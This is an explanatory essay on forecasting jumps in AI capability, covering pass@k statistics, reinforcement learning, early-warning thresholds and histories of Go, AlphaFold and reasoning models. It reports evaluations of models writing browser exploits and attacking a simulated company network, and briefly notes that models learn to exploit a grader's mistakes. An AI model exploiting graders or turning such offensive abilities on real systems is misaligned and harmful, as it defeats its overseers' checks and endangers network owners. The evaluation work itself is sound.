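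### Reading a score near zero

A score of zero gives little information about how close a model is to success. On a test of 100 tasks that each require 30 correct steps, a model that gets 50% of steps right and one that gets 80% right would both probably score zero, but the first would average 15 mistakes per task and the second six. A model can also score zero because it succeeds too rarely for the test to detect, or because it gives the right answer in the wrong format.

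Tests with partial credit, such as ExploitBench, can provide the most useful evidence, a record of how far the model got. When a test reports only complete successes, results on shorter versions of the task are the next best evidence. A model that completes 60% of five-step tasks has an implied accuracy of about 90% per step, and should complete roughly 5% of 30-step tasks if the steps are equally hard. If its developer later reports 20% on the longer tasks, accuracy per step has risen only to about 95%.

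For single-step questions, the probability a model gives the right answer can reveal progress before the model starts to choose that answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score like this before calling a jump real, along with varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the model. But in the Pythia models, the probability of the right answer stayed very low until just before the jump. A better warning sign was that some smaller models trained with other random seeds had already learned the task. This evidence rarely exists for the largest models because training the same model many times costs too much.

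Partial credit can also make a model look closer to success than it is. The p^n formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, but real tasks often depend on one step that is much harder than the rest. A model that gets 29 of 30 steps right but cannot do the remaining one will score zero on the whole task, however much it practices the other 29.

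## Rare successes that come before reliable ones

A model that cannot do a necessary step will fail a task every time, but many failures are partly due to chance. A language model usually picks tokens at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so it can take a good approach to a problem on one attempt and a bad one on the next. When nearly every approach fails, a new capability first appears as an occasional success. A better model, or further training, then makes the successful approach more likely.

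### Measuring a rare success

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. If a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, a test of ten attempts will miss the ability 95% of the time, and even a test of 300 will miss it 22% of the time.

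A score of zero after a few attempts is weak evidence of inability. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. For larger numbers of attempts, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 300 straight failures rule out rates above about 1%.

The formula works for a single task but can mislead when applied to a test average. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has an average score of 20% and a pass@10 of 20%. A model that solves every task one time in five has the same average, but its pass@10 is 89%. Distinguishing between these models requires repeated attempts at each task.

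More attempts also allow more lucky guesses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. This rule excludes most flukes, but also most rare successes. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would meet the standard only 8% of the time. By this measure, newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks. On five of the six, they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently.

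### From two exploits to 181

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the Firefox browser for security flaws. In two weeks the model found 22, of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 as high-severity. The researchers then tested whether it could write exploits for the flaws they had reported. An attempt counted as a success only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the target system. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which together cost about $4,000.

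They called even this "concerning". Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but they thought this gap was unlikely to last very long.

A month later, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic gives the number of trials as 250, so the model produced a working exploit in 72% of them. If Opus 4.6's "several hundred" attempts numbered 300, it succeeded in 0.7% of them, and its true success rate was probably between 0.1% and 2.4%.

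If an exploit took 30 equally hard steps, as in the earlier example, those two success rates would correspond to about 85% and 99% accuracy per step. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this skill, which they attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The two results are not directly comparable because the set-ups differed. In the April test, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran five trials from each. Part of the task was to work out which crashes were worth pursuing. Almost all of the 181 successful trials relied on the same two bugs, so they are not independent demonstrations of skill.

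Both tests also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an attack can do, so neither result shows that the model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox. However, Carlini and colleagues describe a separate browser exploit by Mythos Preview that escaped such barriers.

Two further checks suggest that most of the improvement was real. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the new test, and it could exploit only one bug, unreliably. When the researchers removed the two bugs that Mythos Preview used most, it still did better than the earlier models, and it exploited four different bugs across the two versions of the test.

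ExploitGym allows a broader comparison because it includes 898 flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same prompts and two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and Mythos Preview in 157. The success rate rose about tenfold, from 1.7% to 17%, whereas the Firefox rate rose about a hundredfold.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

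AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" shows partial progress more fully. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this exercise and a shorter one. Performance rose steadily as the models received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

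Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview later averaged 22 and finished the whole exercise in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was the first model to finish. *How good is Mythos?* argues that this was not a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts.

The completions alone are weak evidence of a difference between the two models. If both had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three completions about one time in ten. The rise in the average from 16 steps to 22 is more informative because it uses all 20 attempts. But the four steps that Opus 4.6 didn't complete in its best run could be the hardest.

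Later results make it unlikely that Mythos Preview was just lucky. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the first exercise in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step exercise in two of ten attempts, though AISI's later report puts the number at three. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

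The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more attempts, more computing power or light further training. It can get today's model to produce a result that the next model produces by default. On ExploitBench, for example, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases with the benchmark's standard software. Cheng and colleagues report that only one other model gained full control, in two cases, and only with its own proprietary software.

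A model may succeed at a task only if the tester allows it enough computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its shorter cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. No model finished the 32-step exercise with fewer than 30 million. Tasks that take people longer generally require more tokens, so a low limit tends to cut off the hardest tasks first.

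When the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours of expert work to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit understates the newest models' abilities the most.

Extra computing power does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On the medical test HealthBench, a much larger increase in tokens added only 0.3 points.

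Models can gain more from retrying when they know whether their last answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models resubmit answers added 9 points without this feedback and 25 points with it. People rarely have such feedback when they ask a question whose answer they don't know, but an attacker does, because an exploit either works or fails.

A model can also score badly because it chooses the wrong approach. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most useful bugs. The researchers read a few transcripts and suspected that the model had recognised the best bugs but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once the best ones were gone.

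### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to produce reasoning models, can make rare successes common. In a widely used version, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each answer a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates a value for each attempt, called its advantage:

advantage = (attempt's mark − group's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

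Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the success rate is 0.5%, all 16 attempts fail in 92% of groups.

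The method can therefore turn a high pass@k into a high pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it does more than that. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before training than after it.

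Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found sound reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of the problems. They concluded that the training makes some existing solutions easier to find and can make others disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that these losses occur mostly on problems that the original model solves too rarely for training to reliably include a success.

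*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find the source of this gain, the researchers generated each answer with the model as it was before reinforcement learning, but substituted the trained version's first choice of token wherever the two versions' first choices differed. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain.

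Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. The rest of the recovered gain depended on later choices, which the researchers could not reproduce with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Each borrowed token also affected everything the model wrote after it, so the 4% figure understates the training's contribution.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that repeated sampling does not find. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a small model puzzles in a programming language they had devised. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress. The researchers gave partial credit for each check a program passed, then switched back to pass-or-fail marking. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed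 every check. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved every test puzzle.

Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, by only 0.5 points on average across five models. When they showed the models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before the reinforcement learning, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above its original level. This gain is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning on its own, because a teacher model supplied the worked solutions.

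The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, and that this gives it complex skills it lacked. For example, raising the success rate on each of ten sub-tasks from 50% to 95% would raise success on the whole task from 0.1% to 60%. At 0.1%, a tester would probably see no successes in 100 attempts and call the trained model's ability new, but would see about ten in 10,000 attempts and call it an old ability made more reliable.

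A rare success that a tester can repeat is a good sign that further training could make such successes common. A pass@k of zero is less informative, especially if developers can reward partial progress. These experiments used fairly small open models, so the results may differ for frontier models.

### Early-warning thresholds

A developer that waits until a model succeeds reliably may not have time to prepare safeguards. Some safety policies therefore set an early-warning threshold below the level of concern. The original 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

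The right threshold for an alert depends on how fast success rates rise between tests. With a threshold of 10% on the Firefox task, Opus 4.6 would not have triggered an alert, and Mythos Preview would have been far above the threshold the first time anyone tested the finished model. Testing versions from earlier in training would help, since success rates can change a lot between versions of one model, as they did on the 32-step exercise.

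In the Firefox case, the warning was informal. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote in March that Anthropic would need to consider more safeguards if a model became good at writing exploits. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, although its safety policy did not require it to. The March warning may have been based on more than the two exploits, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for ten days by then.

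A low success rate can be a poor warning because it is already high enough to do harm. An attacker who can test exploits privately needs only one that works, and at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 300 attempts give a 78% chance of at least one. Opus 4.6's two exploits cost about $2,000 each. For tasks like this, a success rate under 1% may already be concerning, which leaves little room to set a warning threshold below it.

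Rare successes can also be a false warning, because they may come from one unusually easy case. Progress on individual tasks is also uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

Some abilities may give no early warning if testers count only complete successes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the first sign of progress was a rise in the share of checks that each program passed.

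## Methods published before the systems that made them famous: Go, protein structure and reasoning models

In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the early signs of success all appeared in one model. Such signs can also be spread across several research groups, each of which develops one part of a later system and gets modest results with it. A larger team then combines the parts, adds some of its own and runs the combined system with far more computing power. The Go program AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the reasoning models o1 and R1 were all developed in roughly this way.

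A sound method can fail for lack of computing power. Before 2012, few researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips now used for most of this work. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the computing power behind the largest training runs then grew by an estimated factor of ten a year. A disappointing result from 2008 might therefore be due more to the hardware than to the method.

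### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The game is hard for computers because there are 361 possible opening moves and no simple rule for judging who is ahead. From 2006, programmers addressed both problems with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many fast, partly random games from the current position and runs more simulations of the first moves that win most often. Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) puts the best of these programs at the level of very strong amateurs, below professionals.

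Professionals sometimes played Go programs in handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan with nine extra stones in August 2008, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four in March 2013. The handicap fell by about one stone a year, the same rate that Christiano found in his graph. Anyone could have drawn a straight line through the two games in 2013 and projected an even contest around the end of 2016, though two games against different opponents are weak evidence.

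The second part of AlphaGo was a neural network that predicts where an expert would play in a given position. Researchers had tried neural networks for Go since at least 1994, without much success. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1994 network that learned by playing against itself and beat a simplistic program called Wally. A 2008 network predicted about 35% of expert moves but could not play at a reasonable level. Other programs, which compared positions with large libraries of patterns, had reached 41% by 2013 but also played weakly.

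Two papers in December 2014 got much better results by making the networks deeper, with more layers of calculation between the position and the predicted move. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, predicted 41% of expert moves in one collection of games and 44% in another. Maddison and colleagues, mostly at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, reached 55%, about as good as a strong amateur. They also tested networks of several sizes against GNU Go, a traditional program:

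| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3% |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 62% |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84% |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 95% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97% |

The narrow network was about as accurate as most earlier predictors and played almost as badly. With another 10 percentage points of accuracy, it went from losing nearly every game to winning most of them. This is the same effect as in the 30-step example.

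Both papers contained evidence that the method could still improve. Clark and Storkey reported that larger networks were nearly always more accurate, and that running time was their main limit. Maddison and colleagues found that their network did only slightly better on its training games than on new ones, which suggested that it was too small to learn everything in the data. When they added tree search, the combination won 87% of its games against the network alone. A crude version of AlphaGo's design was therefore public by the end of 2014, and two of the people who built it, Aja Huang and David Silver, later worked on AlphaGo.

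AlphaGo's main new component was a value network, which estimates which player will win from a given position. DeepMind also improved the move-predicting network by having it play against itself, an idea that goes back to the 1994 program. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

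The day before the match with Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an analysis of how much of this progress came from better ideas. He pointed out that AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

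Hardware alone moved AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Under the standard formula, a player who is 800 points ahead wins about 99% of games. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was impressive but somewhat less sudden than it looked, because the earlier trend came from programs that small teams built and ran on small machines. Christiano gave hardware a smaller role, estimating that it accounted for one stone out of four or five.

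Rival programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's program, which also combined a network with tree search, had gained two or three amateur grades within a few months. Zen briefly reached an even higher grade in January 2016, reportedly after its developer added neural networks. AlphaGo was better than both, but the combination had worked for other developers too.

Experts disagreed about the timing. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a computer victory to take another decade. But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed, so Yamashita might have predicted a later date if he had tried again in 2014.

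Brundage also made his own forecast by extending the relationship between GPUs and playing strength to the longer thinking time of the Lee match. He got a rating of around 3,500, about the same as Lee's. The result fits, but it is a weak test of the method because DeepMind had improved the program in other ways since October.

A well-informed observer in early 2015 could have expected a Go program to reach professional level within a few years, and sooner if a large company took an interest. The papers did not point to the value network or to how much DeepMind would spend. They were even less useful for predicting DeepMind's later Go system, which Christiano put about ten years ahead of the trend.

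### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Knowing the shape helps biologists explain what the protein does, but measuring it takes laborious experiments. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested how well programs predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years, the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

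The usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and count how many amino acids are near their correct positions, using the position of one carbon atom in each. They do this with four cut-offs, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and take the average:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and the score is the average of the four. A prediction with percentages of 30, 60, 80 and 90 scores 65. Because the score gives partial credit at four levels, it can show improvement long before a prediction is good enough to use.

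*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) explains how to read the scores. A random structure scores 20 to 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the finer details are right too. Experimental error makes 100 very unlikely even for a perfect method, and the organisers later put the practical limit at about 90.

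AlphaFold's first important precursor was a method based on co-evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. A program can therefore compare the sequences of many related proteins, find positions that tend to change together, and infer which ones touch. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) traces the basic method to 1999, when researchers could test it only in simulation because biologists had not sequenced enough related proteins. It began to work on real proteins about ten years later.

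For many years, only about 20% of the contacts that programs predicted at CASP were correct. The best group reached 47% in 2016, mainly through better statistical methods that could separate real contacts from indirect links. For example, if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also seem to change together, even when they don't touch. In 2018 the figure rose to 70%, because several groups had begun to use deep neural networks that treat the table of contacts as an image.

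The next step was to predict distances between amino acids, which carry more information than a yes or no for each contact. Jinbo Xu, a leading researcher in the field, published a method for this a few weeks before the 2018 results. AlQuraishi recalls in his post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that some insiders expected Xu's method to win, but DeepMind's first AlphaFold came top on the proteins with no similar known structure. DeepMind seems to have arrived at the same idea independently.

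Xu's program reduced its predictions to upper and lower limits on each distance. AlphaFold kept the probability of every possible distance and turned these probabilities into a smooth function, which let it adjust the structure step by step until it reached the function's lowest point, the predicted shape. DeepMind had first tried more complicated ways of folding the protein, and found halfway through the competition that this simple one was enough. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from such ideas and half from the engineering of a much larger network.

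AlQuraishi, who competed in CASP himself, compared AlphaFold with the field's average progress between 2012 and 2016. The 2018 runner-up improved by almost exactly the amount expected in one two-year round. AlphaFold improved by about 1.8 times that amount, putting it roughly 19 months ahead of the trend. That figure is based on only three competitions, and AlQuraishi advised readers to treat it with great caution. Scores had barely moved in the ten years before 2012, so a longer trend line would have made AlphaFold's lead look much larger.

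AlphaFold 2 made a far bigger jump at the next competition, in late 2020. Its median score was 92.4, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, and it gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. In their report on the competition, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) considered about two-thirds of the best predictions to be as accurate as experiments. For the hardest proteins, the trend line through the best predictions had risen from just over 60 in 2018 to about 85. Other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold by then, so the field as a whole was still improving at a good rate.

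After the first AlphaFold competed in 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that average scores on unfamiliar proteins might reach about 85 in four years if the new trend continued. In a 2019 letter, he changed the estimate to about five years. He privately expected the finer details, with most scores above 90, to take until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 predicted overall shape accurately two to four years sooner than he had forecast, and the finer details about eight years sooner.

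Some people later quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as a correct prediction, but he replied that he "most certainly had not" predicted it. When he first heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of 80. His forecast fitted the rest of the field quite well. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best group was roughly on course for that, while AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms.

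AlQuraishi had a good reason not to extrapolate from DeepMind's first result: he thought it partly reflected the arrival of a large, skilled team, which could happen only once. He also expected that further progress might need new ideas, and DeepMind did add several. He inferred from DeepMind's presentation, which gave few details, that AlphaFold 2 worked directly with the sequences of related proteins instead of statistics that summarised them. DeepMind also trained the whole program together, from the input sequences to the final structure, so that each part learned to reduce the error in the result.

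This end-to-end training had public precursors. AlQuraishi had built one such model, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another at about the same time. Neither could compete with the leading methods in 2018, at least partly because both used much less information about related proteins. An observer who judged methods by their scores would have dismissed end-to-end training, which was one of the main ingredients of AlphaFold 2's success two years later.

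The first AlphaFold was good evidence that scores would keep rising, and a bold forecaster might have seen some chance of a solution by 2020. But little in the published record supported calling that the most likely outcome.

### Reasoning models

The public history of reasoning models is shorter. In January 2022, researchers at Google led by Jason Wei published chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its steps before answering. This raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 18% to 57%. A few months later, another group showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" was often enough to make a model write out its steps.

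STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), published in March 2022, turned step-by-step reasoning from a prompting method into a training method. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process. With a model of 6 billion parameters, STaR scored 10.7% on GSM8K, a modest result even in 2022, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained to give answers directly.

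OpenAI took another approach in May 2023 with a verifier, a second model trained on human judgements to check each step of a solution. The first model wrote many solutions to a problem, and the verifier chose the one it rated highest. Together they solved 78% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. Hunter Lightman, who led the work, later joined the team behind o1.

In February 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but too small to make headlines.

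OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The table shows how its scores, and those of DeepSeek's models, compared on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition for strong US school pupils:

| Model | Announced | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 45% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 52.5% |
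| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the first three scores, although its appendix lists 9.3% for GPT-4o. It says that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through problems, and that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more time to think, but it doesn't explain how to reproduce the training.

The jump was much smaller on other measures. On MMLU, where scores were already near the ceiling, o1 gained about three points over GPT-4o. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview's answers on some language tasks. ARC Prize found only modest scores on its test of abstract visual puzzles. Combined scores across many benchmarks began rising faster with o1, so measuring its lead against the earlier trend would exaggerate how exceptional it was.

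Specialists recognised the techniques on the day of the announcement. Van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed it that day on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, and Rute remarked that it closely resembled methods that already worked for formal proofs. ARC Prize described o1 as step-by-step reasoning applied during training as well as during use. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a long-standing goal of many leading labs.

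Before September 2024, an outsider could reasonably have expected reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, but would have had to guess when and by how much. The published results for STaR and the verifier were on easier tests than AIME, and nobody had published a series of results rising towards 74%.

DeepSeek's model was much easier to foresee. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1's announcement, DeepSeek (2024) released a public preview that it said matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and promised to publish open versions soon. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the preview beat o1-preview on both tests but trailed it on graduate-level science, a set of practical coding tasks and logic puzzles. More thinking helped here too, raising AIME accuracy from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000.

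DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, together with a paper that explained the training. A week later Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Investors were reacting partly to how little DeepSeek had reportedly spent, but the company had already said in December that the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, cost under $6 million. By then it had announced both a cheap, strong base model and a reasoning model close to o1-preview's level.

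*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the pretrained V3 no worked examples of reasoning and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives the final score as 77.9%. It also reports a jump in accuracy and answer length late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which means the earlier limit had been holding the score down.

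A year earlier, the same learning method had added only five points to the small model's MATH score. The tests differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the base model probably explains much of the difference. V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the earlier model, and it already solved some AIME problems. At a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer to learn from 93% of the time. At a success rate of 0.5%, that falls to 8%.

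Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made a similar point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He said that training can make the right answer the model's first choice if it is already among the base model's 15 or so most likely guesses. Science News adds that some of V3's skill may have come indirectly from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data might have included text they generated.

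### Precursors seen from the other direction

All three histories begin with a successful system and go back to its earlier methods. A fairer test would start with methods that looked promising at the time and follow how they turned out.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the main approaches to reasoning that researchers had tried by 2024: models that grade each step, reinforcement learning, and search methods, including the Monte Carlo tree search that had worked well in Go. None had matched o1's general performance. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning but did not use a neural network to grade the answers or the steps, because models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

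The 2023 verifier had the most impressive early score of these methods, but R1-Zero did not use a verifier. Someone who picked a method by its early results would probably have chosen wrongly. The role of verifiers in o1 is less clear because OpenAI has not published the model's training method. But OpenAI did raise o1's AIME score from 74% to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function.

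Protein structure refinement is a clearer example of a promising method that fell short. Refinement programs start from a rough structure and improve it, often by simulating the physics of the atoms. The CASP organisers added a category for refinement in 2008 because they believed it would be essential for atomic accuracy. The results were encouraging for years, and by 2018 the best groups were improving 60% to 70% of the structures they received. But in 2020 only four methods made the structures better on average, and none came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the organisers' original assumption now seemed incorrect.

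Even for the ideas that succeeded, the waiting time varied enormously:

| Idea | First modest result | Later system | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go networks that learn from self-play | 1994 | AlphaGo, October 2015 | 21 years |
| Deep networks that predict Go moves | December 2014 | AlphaGo, October 2015 | 10 months |
| Protein contacts from co-evolution | 1999 | AlphaFold, 2018 | 19 years |
| End-to-end protein models | 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2 years |
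| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | February 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 11 months |

The two longest waits ended after a missing resource became available. Go networks needed more computing power, and co-evolution methods needed more protein sequences. Knowing what limited an early result, and whether that limit is disappearing, can therefore help in judging whether a jump will follow. In 2014 Clark and Storkey reported that running time was holding them back. A method whose results are still improving with scale when the researchers run out of money is a better candidate for a later jump than one whose results have levelled off.

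Investment by a large laboratory is a second useful sign, and it preceded the biggest results in Go and protein structure. But both signs are drawn from a handful of successes, and nobody has counted how many methods showed them and still failed. Refinement, for example, improved steadily for years before it stalled.

It may be easier to forecast a result than to pick the method that will produce it. Bowling predicted that superhuman Go was at most five years away, and he didn't need to know about value networks to do so. AlQuraishi understood the methods for predicting protein structure as well as almost anyone outside DeepMind, and had built an early form of one of AlphaFold 2's main components, but he still expected the finer details to take about eight years longer than they did.

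## Models that exist before the public can use them

AlQuraishi could compare DeepMind's protein predictions with everyone else's only once every two years, when CASP published its scores, so he saw two years of the company's work as a single result. Most AI developers don't follow such a regular schedule, but they also release models at intervals, and each release contains the progress made since the last one.

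Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month and the company releases it once a year. The staff see twelve small gains, while the public sees one gain of 12 points. The delay between training and release can exaggerate this further. If progress inside the company is steady, then:

months of progress shown = months between releases + delay before the first release − delay before the second

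Suppose a company releases two models a year apart, the first nine months after finishing it and the second three months after. The models were finished 18 months apart, so the second release shows 18 months of progress after only a year. An outsider would conclude that the company had sped up, although only its release schedule had changed. If the company had held the second model longer than the first, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

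Most people notice a model only when it comes in a form they can easily use, which adds another delay. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. The model could translate or answer questions, but users had to write prompts that showed the pattern they wanted, as with any pretrained model. Afridi and colleagues distinguish its capability from its usability. GPT-3 took about two years to gain a million users, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022).

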